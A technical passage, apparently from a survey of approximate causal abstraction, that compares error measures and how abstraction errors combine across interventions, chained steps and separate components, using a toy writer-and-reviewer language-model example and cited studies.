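| C ← correct, with w1 and w2 used equally often and the results pooled | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It limits the error in any event's probability and measures how well someone could tell the models apart. Suppose a fair coin decides which model produces an outcome, and someone who sees only the outcome guesses the model. For W ← w1, the best guesser is right 55% of the time, which is one half plus half the total variation of 0.1.

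The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much information, in bits, the outcome gives about that coin. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. Rischel and Weichwald (2021) use this distance in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* and describe a game that could measure it against reality. A player sees an outcome, states a probability p that it came from the real system, and scores 1 + log₂ p if it did and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if it came from the model. (The paper prints minus signs before the logarithms, which would reward bad guesses.) The best possible average score is the divergence, about 0.014 bits for W ← w1. The distance is larger for w1 than for w2, although both acceptance probabilities are wrong by 0.1, because the same difference gives more information about a rarer event. The low-level reviewer rejects w1 half as often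 as the high-level model predicts, and w2 one and a half times as often.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_h P(h) \log_2 \frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the low-level distribution P from the high-level distribution Q is the average number of extra bits needed to record low-level outcomes using a code designed for the high-level model. It is infinite if the high-level model assigns probability zero to an outcome that can occur in the low-level model. For example, a high-level reviewer that accepted every correct answer would have a total variation error of only 0.1 for W ← w1, but an infinite divergence. This is useful when overlooking a rare outcome would be disastrous. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions (reversing them changes it from 0.053 to 0.064). Small divergences at successive levels of abstraction do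 not guarantee a small divergence overall.

None of these measures depends on how different two outcomes are. Suppose the reviewer gives a score from 1 to 10. If the real score is always 7, a model that always predicts 8 and one that always predicts 1 both have a total variation error of 1. The Wasserstein distance instead measures the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so the errors are 1 and 6 points. If all different outcomes are one unit apart, it equals total variation.

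Rischel and Weichwald treat the measure of Beckers and colleagues as a Wasserstein distance. The two are equal for a single intervention if the contexts can be matched optimally. But the measure of Beckers and colleagues requires the same matching for every intervention, so in the XOR example it gives an error of 1 even though the Wasserstein distance is 0 for each intervention.

Any measure based on a distance between states requires somebody to choose that distance. Beckers and colleagues think the choice depends on the application, and suggest giving each variable a weight, which can be zero for variables that a researcher doesn't care about. Rischel and Weichwald object that the modeller must decide how much the high-level variables matter just after inventing them, before knowing whether they are any good. They also argue that somebody who knows the model's purpose well enough to choose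 a distance could instead test whether the model recommends good actions for that purpose.

The second objection is strong when there is one well-defined decision to make. But people often know that a large numerical error is worse than a small one without knowing every decision the model will inform. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon don't avoid the issue either, since they treat all mistakes between outcomes as equally serious. That is reasonable for "accept" and "reject" but not for temperatures, where predicting 20.1 degrees instead of 20.0 would count as completely wrong.

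### Combining errors across interventions

Beckers and colleagues take the worst intervention, which gives 0.1 for the three interventions on the writer's text. Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, use an average instead, with a probability q(i) for each intervention:

$$e(\tau) = \sum_i q(i)\; \mathcal{D}\big(\tau(P_L^{\,i}),\, P_H^{\,\omega(i)}\big).$$

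They treat all interventions as equally likely unless the modeller has reason to weight some more heavily. For the writer's three texts, this gives an average error of 0.067. If the writer had 98 wrong texts instead of one, and the reviewer accepted each with probability 0.2, the average over all 100 texts would fall to 0.002, though the model would be just as wrong about correct answers. An average therefore means little without the list of interventions and their weights. The worst case doesn't have this problem, but it can come from an intervention that nobody will make.

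The third option is to count only serious errors. For a threshold β, Beckers and colleagues measure the probability of a context in which the distance is at least β, again for the worst intervention:

$$\min_{\tau_U:\ \tau_U(P_L) = P_H}\; \max_i\; P_L\big(\{u : D(u,i) \ge \beta\}\big).$$

Suppose one model's temperature predictions are always wrong by 1 degree, while another's are perfect in 99 contexts out of 100 and wrong by 100 degrees in the last. Both have an average error of 1 degree. If we instead measure error as the fraction of contexts in which the prediction is off by more than 10 degrees, the first model has an error of 0 and the second an error of 0.01.

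An older measure, the structural intervention distance of Peters and Bühlmann, counts the pairs of variables for which intervening on the first has different effects on the second in the two models. Beckers and colleagues object that it tests only one variable at a time and records whether two distributions differ but not by how much. It also requires both models to have the same variables, so it can't compare a low-level model with a high-level one.

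### Averaging distances and pooling distributions

A high-level intervention usually has many low-level implementations. C ← correct can mean W ← w1 or W ← w2, and a heating engineer can raise a room's temperature with countless arrangements of fast and slow molecules. Taking the worst implementation would include one that superheats a single corner of the room. Beckers and colleagues point out that people often know more than this. For example, a heater with a fan almost always spreads the heat fairly evenly. They represent such knowledge by a distribution K(i | j), the probability that low-level intervention i implements high-level intervention j. (It is positive only if i translates to j.) The error becomes

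$$\min_{\tau_U:\ \tau_U(P_L) = P_H}\; \max_{j}\; \sum_u P_L(u) \sum_i K(i \mid j)\, D(u,i).$$

Rischel and Weichwald also use a distribution over implementations, but they mix the resulting outcomes before measuring any distance. Leaving contexts aside, the two approaches are

$$\text{averaging: } \sum_i K(i \mid j)\, \mathcal{D}\big(\tau(P_L^{\,i}), P_H^{\,j}\big), \qquad \text{pooling: } \mathcal{D}\Big(\sum_i K(i \mid j)\, \tau(P_L^{\,i}),\; P_H^{\,j}\Big).$$

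Suppose an operator implements C ← correct by using w1 and w2 equally often. Each text has a distance of 0.1 from the high-level model, so the average error is 0.1. Pooling the acceptance probabilities before measuring the distance gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, which matches the high-level model's prediction, so the error is 0. The prediction is too low for w1 and too high for w2, and these errors cancel when pooled but not when the distances are averaged, because distances are never negative. With total variation, pooling never gives a larger error than averaging. With the Jensen–Shannon distance it sometimes does, because that distance is the square root of a divergence. For example, if the high-level model gives an event probability 0, and two equally likely implementations give it probabilities of 0 and 1, the averaged distance is 0.5 and the pooled distance is 0.56.

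The pooled error depends heavily on the mix. If the operator uses w1 nine times out of ten, the pooled acceptance probability is 0.88 and the error rises to 0.08, while the averaged error stays at 0.1. A pooled error of 0 doesn't mean that the implementations have similar effects. Rischel and Weichwald say they expect a large error when one high-level intervention covers low-level interventions with very different effects, but their formula doesn't ensure this. A model of total cholesterol could have a pooled error of 0 for an even mix of diets that raise LDL and diets that raise HDL, and still be wrong about every diet.

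The same cancellation can happen across questions. Without intervention, the error is 0.09 for easy questions and 0.06 for hard ones, an average of 0.075. But the model predicts too few acceptances for easy questions and too many for hard ones, so pooling the questions reduces the error to 0.015. Rischel and Weichwald prevent this by taking the largest error over all sets of high-level variables that an intervention could fix. If the question is one of these variables, setting it to "easy" gives a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.11, so the error for the pair as a whole is at least 0.11.

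Pooling is appropriate when the mix of implementations is stable and only long-run frequencies matter, as when an operator always picks the text at random. If somebody can choose or observe the implementation, the separate distances are more informative. The caption of the climate diagram in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* describes comparing pooled distributions, but Beckers and colleagues average distances in their formula. Any claim about the error should therefore include the formula used.

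### Four routes between the levels

In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) extend the two-route test by allowing movement down as well as up. To go from a high-level value to low-level ones, they spread its probability evenly over all the low-level values that map to it, so "correct" becomes w1 or w2, each with probability one half. This gives four measures, which differ in the levels of the intervention and the outcome.

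The last two columns apply them to each half of the example, treating the question as an ordinary variable, and give the largest total variation distance over the possible inputs. Zennaro and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon instead.

| Measure | Intervention | Outcome | Effect of question on answer | Effect of answer on verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | low level | high level | 0 | 0.1 |
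| Interventional information loss | low level | low level | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | high level | high level | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | high level | low level | 0.45 | 0 |

Interventional consistency is the ordinary two-route error. It is 0 for the writer, whose half of the example fits exactly. The information loss is 0.45 because the high-level model doesn't specify which correct text the writer produced. After an easy question, the writer produces w1 with probability 0.9 and never produces w2, but reconstructing the text from C gives each a probability of 0.45. If somebody replaced the writer with its high-level version and passed the reconstructed texts to the real reviewer, the reviewer would accept 74% of answers to easy questions instead of 83%.

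The two superresolution measures start from a high-level intervention. Both are 0 for the reviewer because the even spread over w1 and w2 combines them in exactly the proportions needed to match the high-level model. Zennaro and colleagues acknowledge that an even spread may be physically meaningless. They also prove that, of the four measures, information loss is always the largest and superresolution information loss the smallest.

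A useless high-level model can also have a low interventional consistency error. A model with only one possible state always has an error of 0, since both routes end at that state. In one example, a model of smoking and health has an error of about 0.385, so it scores worse than the one-state model.

In a simulation, Zennaro and colleagues fitted a small health model to a larger model of lung cancer, once by minimizing interventional consistency error and once by minimizing information loss. The first version matched the larger model almost perfectly on how many smokers and non-smokers needed further tests. They then replaced part of the larger model with each version and used the result to predict car accidents. The full model gave accident probabilities of 0.68 for non-smokers and 0.77 for smokers. The version with the lowest consistency error gave 0.26 and 0.34, and the version with the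 least information loss gave 0.43 and 0.68. Minimizing consistency error therefore worked better when the small model's output was used directly, while minimizing information loss worked better when that output was fed back into the larger model.

The set of effects to test can also vary. Testing every pair of separate sets of variables takes roughly 2^(2n) comparisons for n high-level variables, or about a million for ten. Testing only the effect of each variable's direct causes takes about n. In a second simulation, the goal was to predict lung cancer from environmental conditions. Abstractions chosen with this short list of effects or a custom one came closer to the target than one chosen with a longer list, which had forced a compromise with effects irrelevant to the goal.

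### Errors when the environment changes

All these measures assume known distributions over contexts. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* instead looks for the worst case among distributions close to the observed ones. It draws a "ball" around the observed distribution at each level, containing every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance, and seeks the map with the smallest worst-case error:

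$$\min_\tau\; \max_{P_L \in B_L,\; P_H \in B_H}\; \sum_i q(i)\, \mathcal{D}\big(\tau(P_L^{\,i}),\, P_H^{\,\omega(i)}\big).$$

The method considers only linear maps, which multiply the low-level variables by a matrix T. With N samples at each level, let Z_i be the table of differences between the mapped low-level samples and the high-level ones under intervention i, and measure the error by the sum of their squares. If the samples at the two levels can shift by total amounts of at most r_L and r_H, the worst-case error is at most

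$$\sum_i q(i)\,\big(\|Z_i\| + r_L \|T\| + r_H\big)^2,$$

where ‖Z_i‖ is the square root of that sum of squares and ‖T‖ is the most that T can stretch any vector. A map that greatly magnifies some low-level variables is therefore vulnerable to small changes in them.

In experiments with two linear simulated systems, the robust maps were slightly worse than ordinary ones on clean data and better once there was enough noise. In a nonlinear system, they were better even without added noise. On fully corrupted images of coloured digits, the robust method had an error of 215, compared with 471 for the best alternative. Choosing the radius by its results reduced the error to 48, which suggests that the radius from the paper's theory was far too conservative. On data from battery manufacturing, the robust method had an error of 297, compared with 320 for the alternative, but the standard deviations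 were about 150 or more, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

The paper presents uniform transformation as the limiting case where the radius is unlimited. But uniform transformation requires only some suitable high-level distribution for each low-level one, while the robust error compares every low-level distribution in the ball with every high-level one, including pairs that describe different environments. The writer's half of the example is exact, but if 70% of questions are easy at the low level and 30% at the high level, the probability of a correct answer is 0.81 at the low level and 0.69 at the high level. So even an exact abstraction can have a positive robust error, and these errors are meaningful only when compared with others for the same radius.

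### Splitting an approximate abstraction

People often explain an approximate abstraction as an exact one combined with an approximation. To obtain the ideal gas law, for instance, a physicist first pretends that molecules collide without friction and then replaces their average kinetic energy with temperature. Beckers and colleagues show that combining the steps works in either order for deterministic models:

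- If a high-level model is exact and another high-level model is always within α of it, the second model's abstraction error is at most α.
- If a simplified low-level model is always within α of the real one, and a high-level model abstracts the simplified model exactly, the abstraction error for the real one is at most kα. Here k is the largest factor by which tau stretches the distance between corresponding outcomes of the two low-level models.

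The reverse is not always possible. In one of their examples, the low-level variables A, B and C are all 0 unless somebody intervenes. The high-level variables D and E record whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C:

$$D = A \oplus B, \qquad E = B \oplus C.$$

In the high-level model, D and E are always 0. The allowed interventions set A or B to 0 or 1, or do nothing, and all of them translate to doing nothing. Setting B to 1 makes both D and E equal to 1, so the error is √2 in straight-line distance.

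Changing the low-level rules can't make the high-level model exact without creating a cycle. A would have to equal B whenever somebody set B, and B would have to equal A whenever somebody set A, so each would have to influence the other. Changing the high-level rules doesn't help either, because the model would have to produce several different results in the same context when nobody intervenes.

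This problem can't arise at the low level if each high-level variable summarizes its own group of low-level variables. Beckers and colleagues prove that one can then always change the low-level rules to make the high-level model exact. For each context and intervention, their construction takes the high-level prediction and chooses low-level values that map to it. Its running time is polynomial in the number of combinations of context and intervention. Without such groups, checking a proposed split is quick, but finding one may require a long search.

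For the writer and reviewer, the change is to replace the acceptance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 with 0.8. The high-level model is an exact abstraction of this altered system, which differs from the real one by 0.1 for the worst text. No split in the other order exists, because any high-level model with the variables C and V has the same conflict between w1 and w2. (Groups can also lead to high-level cycles, so they don't guarantee a split in that order.)

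The theorem doesn't limit how much the low-level rules have to change. Even a high-level reviewer that rejects every correct answer and accepts every wrong one would be an exact abstraction of some altered low-level model. The existence of a split is therefore no evidence that an abstraction is good. An abstraction should be judged by the distance between the altered model and the real one.

### Testing the measures on known systems

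In July 2026, Méloux and colleagues tested how well different measures separate correct high-level explanations from incorrect ones. They built ten systems with known explanations: a gas, a predator–prey population, two models of heat flow, a magnet, a small transformer compiled from a known program, a gene network, a logic circuit, a transistor circuit and the MOS 6502 processor, which they modelled at three levels of detail. They also made invalid explanations for each system. In the logic circuit, for example, the invalid explanation used "or" where the circuit used "exclusive or".

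Their own measure is the causal abstraction error (CAE). It averages the distance between the two routes over interventions and contexts. One version draws a high-level intervention j and then a low-level implementation, while the other draws a low-level intervention and translates it upwards:

$$\text{CAE}_\downarrow = \mathbb{E}_{j}\, \mathbb{E}_{i \mid j}\, \mathbb{E}_{u}\, D(u,i), \qquad \text{CAE}_\uparrow = \mathbb{E}_{i}\, \mathbb{E}_{u}\, D(u,i).$$

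For random systems, a distance between distributions can replace the average over contexts. CAE also tests a property called faithfulness by disturbing low-level variables that the explanation leaves out. If disturbing one of these supposedly irrelevant variables changes the result, the error rises.

CAE was compared with more than thirty other measures. These tested, for example, whether the two models' outputs matched, whether the models were similarly sensitive to inputs, and whether the high-level variables could be read from the low-level state. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good measure had to give valid explanations a score of at most 0.10 and invalid ones a score of at least 0.15. Measures based on causal abstraction best separated valid explanations from invalid ones and applied to the most systems.

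Six smaller tests used errors that are hard to notice. In one, the low-level rules are m = 2x and z = m + 3, but the explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so the mistake can be found only by observing m or intervening on it. In another, a hidden backup path affects the output only when somebody disturbs two variables that are irrelevant according to the explanation. CAE was the only measure to detect all six errors. Without the faithfulness test, it missed the backup path and a hidden resource that changed the final size of a prey population. Interchange intervention accuracy, a popular measure for neural networks, copies an internal state from one run into another and checks whether the two models still give the same output. It detected only two of the six errors.

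For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation almost every time, though the gas needed more. Rare mistakes also took more interventions to find. In a set of compiled transformers, the explanation was wrong only when the first item in a list was the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed for a 95% chance of detection grew in proportion to ℓ, regardless of network size.

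The study is good evidence that interventions are necessary, but weaker evidence about random systems such as language models, because all its high-level models are deterministic. In several systems, including the gas and the predator–prey population, the low-level simulator itself calculates the high-level quantities, so tau doesn't have to compute them. The faithfulness test was also limited. Méloux and colleagues name only two of the ten systems as having left-out variables to disturb, and according to their appendix, one of those, the logic circuit, has none.

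The faithfulness test suits the claim that the left-out variables have no effect, but many abstraction claims are weaker than that. An abstraction can leave out a variable that carries influence between two retained variables and still be exact if nobody intervenes on that variable, even though disturbing it would change the result. In the study, variables classed as "internal", such as wires inside a logic gate, are exempt from the test, so the modeller's classification affects the score.

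The thresholds don't transfer directly to other cases either. The sampling scheme picks uniformly at random how many high-level variables to set, then which ones, then their values. In the writer and reviewer example, this sets C alone a quarter of the time and makes it "correct" in half of those cases. With total variation as the distance, the top-down CAE is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0125. The bottom-up version is 0.017, because two of the writer's three texts are correct. Both are far below 0.10, so the high-level model would count as valid, although it gives the wrong acceptance probability for every correct text.

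## Abstracting in several steps

People often build a coarse model from an intermediate model instead of from the system itself. For example, one team might reduce the writer's texts to "correct" and "wrong", and a second team might simplify the resulting model further without running the two language models. The second team then knows how its model relates to the intermediate one, but it wants to know how its model relates to the writer and reviewer.

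### Chaining exact abstractions

Write τ₁ and ω₁ for the maps from the low level to the middle, and τ₂ and ω₂ for the maps from the middle to the high level. If both steps are exact transformations, then for every allowed low-level intervention i,

$$\tau_2\big(\tau_1(P_L^{\,i})\big) = \tau_2\big(P_M^{\,\omega_1(i)}\big) = P_H^{\,\omega_2(\omega_1(i))}.$$

The first equality holds because the middle model is exact for the low-level one, and the second because the high-level model is exact for the middle one. The combined omega reaches every allowed high-level intervention and preserves order, since both of its parts do. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 5.

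The argument needs both steps to use the same middle model, including its list of interventions and its distribution over contexts. Suppose one team's model sets the probability of accepting a correct answer to 0.82, which is right when half the questions are easy. Another team then simplifies this model but assumes that 80% of the questions are easy. Both teams' claims can be true, but they can't be combined, because the middle model would need a probability of 0.87 to match the low-level system on the second team's mix of questions.

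Uniform transformations avoid this problem. For every low-level distribution there is a matching middle one, and for every middle distribution there is a matching high-level one, so Beckers and Halpern can prove in their Theorem 3.9 that the steps combine. (The theorem prints the maps in the reverse of the usual order. The low-to-middle maps have to come first.)

Tau-abstractions also combine, provided that both steps use the same list of allowed interventions for the middle model. The combined map is surjective because both maps are, and it translates interventions in the same way as the two separate steps. If τ₁ sends the states compatible with a low-level intervention to exactly those compatible with Y ← y, and τ₂ sends these to exactly those compatible with Z ← z, then the combined map sends the original states to exactly those compatible with Z ← z.

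### Where strong abstraction fails to chain

Strong tau-abstraction doesn't let the modeller choose the list, and this can break the chain. Suppose a writer produces a draft B and copies it into a final version A, and a reviewer gives a verdict C. Each variable is 1 for "correct" or "accept" and 0 otherwise, and U determines whether the draft is correct:

- Low level: B = U, A = B, C = A.
- Middle level: Y = (U, U), and C equals the first part of Y. The pair Y stands for (A, B).
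- High level: h = U, C = h. The variable h stands for the first part of Y, which is the final version.

The low-to-middle step only merges A and B into the pair Y. An intervention that sets just one of A and B leaves half of Y free, so it has no translation. Every intervention that has a translation gives matching results in the two models. For example, setting (A, B) to (1, 0) makes C equal to 1 in both. Every middle-level intervention is available, so this is a strong tau-abstraction, and it is also constructive, with the groups {A, B} and {C}.

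The middle-to-high step drops the second part of Y, which nothing depends on. Setting Y to (1, 0) or (1, 1) translates to h ← 1, and C is 1 in every case. This step is also strong and constructive.

The combined map keeps A and C and ignores B. Its translations are different from those of the low-to-middle step:

| Low-level intervention | Translation to the middle level | Translation by the combined map | Is the high-level prediction right? |
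|---|---|---|---|
| A ← a and B ← b | Y ← (a, b) | h ← a | yes |
| C ← c | C ← c | C ← c | yes |
| A ← a | none | h ← a | yes |
| B ← b | none | do nothing | no |

Under the combined map, setting the draft leaves all four combinations of A and C possible, so the rule translates it as no intervention. But in the same context, B ← 0 leads to a wrong final version and a rejection, while B ← 1 leads to a correct final version and an acceptance. No high-level model can give both results without an intervention. The combined map is therefore not a strong tau-abstraction, so it is not a constructive one in Beckers and Halpern's sense either.

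This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.9, which covers only interventions that the low-to-middle step allows. B ← b had no translation in that step, so it went untested. It gained one when the middle-to-high step discarded the half of Y that had made it untranslatable.

The repair is to allow only interventions that both steps can translate, which here means setting A and B together or setting neither. With only these interventions allowed, the result is an ordinary tau-abstraction. This restriction is slightly stronger than necessary. Setting A alone also gives correct predictions, so it would be enough to forbid setting B without A, but finding that out requires testing the combined map against the low-level model.

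Constructive abstraction avoids this difficulty in the version that tests only interventions on whole groups. Each high-level variable stands for the union of the low-level groups represented by its middle-level variables. An intervention on the whole union maps to an intervention on those middle-level variables, which in turn maps to one on the high-level variable.

| Definition | Do two steps always combine? |
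|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Yes, if both steps use the same middle model, list and distribution |
| Uniform transformation | Yes, if both steps use the same middle model and list |
| Tau-abstraction | Yes, under the same condition |
| Strong tau-abstraction | No, but the result is a tau-abstraction for the interventions that translate at both steps |
| Constructive abstraction, tested on every intervention with a translation | No, for the same reason |
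| Constructive abstraction, tested on whole groups | Yes |

### Two small errors can make a large one

When the steps are approximate, the natural hope is that the combined error is at most the sum of the separate ones. Whether it is depends on the distance. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of a room with two air conditioners, each set independently to a level from 1 to 100, with all levels equally likely. The temperature also runs from 1 to 100. The probability that it equals n is proportional to

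- 1/n² if both air conditioners are at level 100,
- 1/n³ if only the first one is,
- 1/100ⁿ if the first one is at any other level.

The middle model removes the influence of the second air conditioner by averaging over its settings, and the high-level model removes the influence of the first one as well. Suppose somebody sets both to 100. The probability of a temperature above 1 is then 39% in the low-level model, 17% in the middle one and about 1.2% in the high-level one. (The paper gives the last figure as 0.01%, which doesn't fit its own formulas.)

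| Measure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Sum | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Total variation distance | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The first two rows are Rischel and Weichwald's figures, which use natural logarithms. With base 2, the divergences would be 1.44 times as large and the Jensen–Shannon distances 1.20 times as large, so the comparison with the sum would not change. The total variation distances follow from the same probabilities. They add up exactly because both steps move probability in the same direction, towards a temperature of 1.

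The Kullback–Leibler divergence understates the error in the later step because it weights each outcome by its probability in the more detailed of the two models being compared. The middle model makes high temperatures too rare. The next step makes them about a hundred times rarer still, but this adds little to the divergence because the middle model already gives them little weight. The divergence is large when measured from the low-level model, where these temperatures are common.

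Rischel and Weichwald prove that the overall divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence of each step is arbitrarily small. For example, if an event has probability 1 in 100 at the low level, 1 in 10,000 in the middle and e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ at the top, the divergences of the two steps are about 0.04 and 0.10, but the overall divergence is about 9.9.

### Why the other errors at most add up

The additive bound needs only two properties of a distance D:

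- The triangle inequality: D(P, R) ≤ D(P, Q) + D(Q, R).
- Further processing never increases the distance: D(τ(P), τ(Q)) ≤ D(P, Q).

Take a low-level intervention i, and let j = ω₁(i) and k = ω₂(j) be its translations. By the triangle inequality,

$$D\big(\tau_2\tau_1(P_L^{\,i}),\, P_H^{\,k}\big) \le D\big(\tau_2\tau_1(P_L^{\,i}),\, \tau_2(P_M^{\,j})\big) + D\big(\tau_2(P_M^{\,j}),\, P_H^{\,k}\big).$$

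The last term is the error of the middle-to-high step for j. The term before it applies τ₂ to both distributions, so removing τ₂ cannot make the distance smaller. Without τ₂, that term is the error of the low-to-middle step for i. The combined error for i is therefore at most the sum of the two errors, and the same holds for the worst intervention.

Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon distance have both properties. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has the processing property but violates the triangle inequality.

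In the running example, suppose another team rounds the middle model's acceptance probabilities from 0.8 to 0.75 for correct answers and from 0.2 to 0.25 for wrong ones. The low-to-middle step has a worst error of 0.1 and the rounding adds at most 0.05, so the combined error is at most 0.15. For w1, the error reaches this bound, since 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15. For w2, it is only 0.05, because the rounding cancels half of the earlier error.

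Zennaro and colleagues point out that a further step can also reduce the total error. A lower error doesn't necessarily mean a better abstraction, since merging everything into one state reduces the error to zero. The bound can also become too loose to be useful. If ten steps have errors of 0.05 each, the bound guarantees only that the total is at most 0.5, though the true figure may be far lower. When the low-level model is still available and takes little compute to run, it makes more sense to measure the combined error directly.

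Rischel and Weichwald's own error pools the low-level implementations of a high-level intervention, so their proof also needs the fact that choosing at random among interventions can't produce a larger distance than the worst of them does. They also apply the bound to reality. If experiments show that the middle model is within a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.15 of the real system, and a simplification of it has an error of 0.10, the simpler model is within 0.25 of the real system, and no new experiments are needed to show this. This requires measuring the simpler model's variables by converting measurements of the middle model's variables, and carrying out its interventions through the middle model's interventions. The simpler model may be closer to reality than the middle one, because the bound doesn't account for the direction of the errors.

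### Maps that stretch distances

The Wasserstein distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but further processing can increase the distance. Suppose the middle model predicts a review score of 8 out of 10 when the real score is 7, an error of 1. If the high-level model expresses scores as percentages, the same mistake becomes an error of 10. Rischel and Weichwald give a similar example with two points that are 1 apart at one level and 2 apart at the next. They note that the additive bound holds again if no map stretches distances.

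Without that restriction, a factor appears. If τ₂ makes distances at most s times as large, every bit of probability has to move at most s times as far after the mapping as before it. The argument above then gives

$$e_{LH} \le s\, e_{LM} + e_{MH},$$

where the three errors belong to the combined step, the low-to-middle step and the middle-to-high step.

Beckers and colleagues give two bounds for combining an approximation with an exact abstraction, α and kα, and both fit this formula. If the abstraction comes first (their Proposition 5.1), e_LM is zero, and if the approximation comes first (Proposition 5.2), e_MH is zero. Their k can be smaller than s because it depends only on pairs of outcomes that the two low-level models produce in the same context under the same intervention.

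The size of the factor depends on how the modeller measures distance at each level. In the election with groups of 33 voters, if the low-level distance between two states is the number of votes that differ, adding up a group's votes never increases the distance. If the low-level distance is instead the largest difference in any single vote, two states at distance 1 can have group totals that differ by 33. A claim that the low-level approximation has an error of "at most 1" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which distance was used.

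Errors also combine when they are measured as the probability of a serious mistake, but both the thresholds and the probabilities add up. Suppose that, in the matched contexts, the low-to-middle step is wrong by 10 degrees or more with probability at most 1%, and the middle-to-high step is wrong by 5 degrees or more with probability at most 2%. If τ₂ doesn't increase distances, the combined prediction is wrong by 15 degrees or more with probability at most 3%. It could still be wrong by 12 degrees much more often.

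### Averages need matching interventions

Méloux and colleagues prove the additive bound for the causal abstraction error (CAE), which averages over interventions instead of taking the worst one. With total variation as the distance, the CAE of the combined abstraction is at most the sum of the CAEs of its steps, and if the low-to-middle step is exact, the combined CAE equals the CAE of the middle-to-high step.

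The proof is the one above, with an average taken at the end, so the averages at different levels must use compatible distributions over interventions. For the bottom-up version of CAE, translating the random low-level interventions to the middle level must produce the distribution used in the middle-to-high test. For the top-down version, choosing implementations one level at a time must give the same distribution as choosing them in one step.

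This assumption is easy to violate. Suppose the writer has nine correct texts and one wrong text, and the reviewer accepts each correct text with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. Reducing the texts to C is then exact. A third model accepts correct texts with probability 0.6 and wrong ones with probability 0.2, so its error is 0.2 for correct texts and 0 for wrong ones. Testing it against the middle model, with C ← correct and C ← wrong used equally often, gives an average error of 0.1. Testing it against the writer's ten texts, with each used equally often, gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is more than the sum of the errors of the two steps, 0 + 0.1. The bound holds again if the middle-level test uses C ← correct nine times out of ten.

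Méloux and colleagues state that uniform distributions are sufficient if each merged value covers the same number of lower-level values, but that condition fails here. The top-down version avoids the problem because it starts from C at both stages and gives 0.1 each time.

Méloux and colleagues also extend the bound to the Kullback–Leibler divergence by adding a further term. For any three distributions P, Q and R, the divergence from P to R exceeds the sum of the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R by at most 2 × TV(P, Q) × α, where α is the largest absolute value of log(Q/R). In the air-conditioner example, TV(P, Q) is 0.22 and α is about 4.6, because the middle model gives some temperatures a hundred times the probability that the high-level model does. The excess could therefore be as large as 2.0, and its actual value is 0.91. They conclude that well-controlled steps still give a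 well-controlled result. That is true only if α is small, and in the example with e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ it is about 990.

Measures that also map from the high level down to the low level raise a different problem. Zennaro and colleagues state that, for all four of their measures, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the steps. But three of the four spread a high-level value evenly over the low-level values that map to it, and doing this in one step can give a different result from doing it in two. Suppose a third model merges "correct" and "wrong" into "any answer" and predicts that the reviewer accepts any supplied answer with probability 0.5.

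- Spreading "any answer" over "correct" and "wrong" gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so this step has no superresolution information loss. The reduction of texts to C had none for the reviewer either.
- Spreading "any answer" directly over the three texts gives (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6, so the combined abstraction has an error of 0.1.

The bound holds for all four measures if the combined abstraction spreads values one level at a time. This may be what Méloux and colleagues mean when they write that the stochastic treatment in this earlier work doesn't preserve composition. Rischel and Weichwald avoid the ambiguity because their abstractions include an explicit rule for implementing interventions, and chaining two abstractions also chains their rules.

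### Networks of models

With more than one middle model, there can be several routes from the same low-level model to the same high-level one, and the routes can give different results even if every step looks exact. For example, suppose the models are linear and the low-level variables X₁ and X₂ are independent and standard normal. One middle model keeps only X₁ and another keeps only X₂. The high-level model has a single standard normal variable h, which stands for X₁ on one route and X₂ on the other.

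Without interventions, both routes give the right distribution for h. But h stands for X₁ on one route and X₂ on the other, so setting X₁ to 5 translates to h ← 5 on the first route and does not affect h on the second.

In a linear model each tau is a matrix, and a route's combined map is the product of its matrices. If T is that product and Σ is the covariance matrix of the low-level variables, the mapped variables have covariance TΣTᵀ. Here Σ is the identity, and every row (cos θ, sin θ) gives h a variance of 1, so the distribution of h doesn't determine which combination of X₁ and X₂ it represents. Checking whether two routes agree requires comparing the products of their matrices, or intervening on X₁ and seeing whether both routes predict the same change.

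The triangle inequality provides another check, which also works for approximate abstractions. If both routes translate a low-level intervention to the same high-level one, the two high-level distributions they produce can't be further apart than the sum of the routes' errors. A larger gap means that the error estimate for at least one step is too low.

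## Combining abstractions of separate components

People often divide the work of summarizing a large system. One team summarizes the writer, another summarizes the reviewer, and somebody joins the two summaries. The joined summary can be wrong even if each team has tested its own part and found no error.

### Both parts pass and the whole fails

The writer's team asks the writer easy and hard questions and counts the correct answers. It finds rates of 0.9 and 0.6, which match the high-level model exactly, so its error is 0. The reviewer's team has no access to the writer, so it collects equal numbers of w1 and w2, gives them to the reviewer and pools the verdicts. The reviewer accepts 0.8 of the correct answers and 0.2 of the wrong ones, which also match the high-level model exactly, so this error is 0 too.

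Then somebody connects the writer to the reviewer.

| Question | Acceptance in the real system | Prediction of the joined summary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
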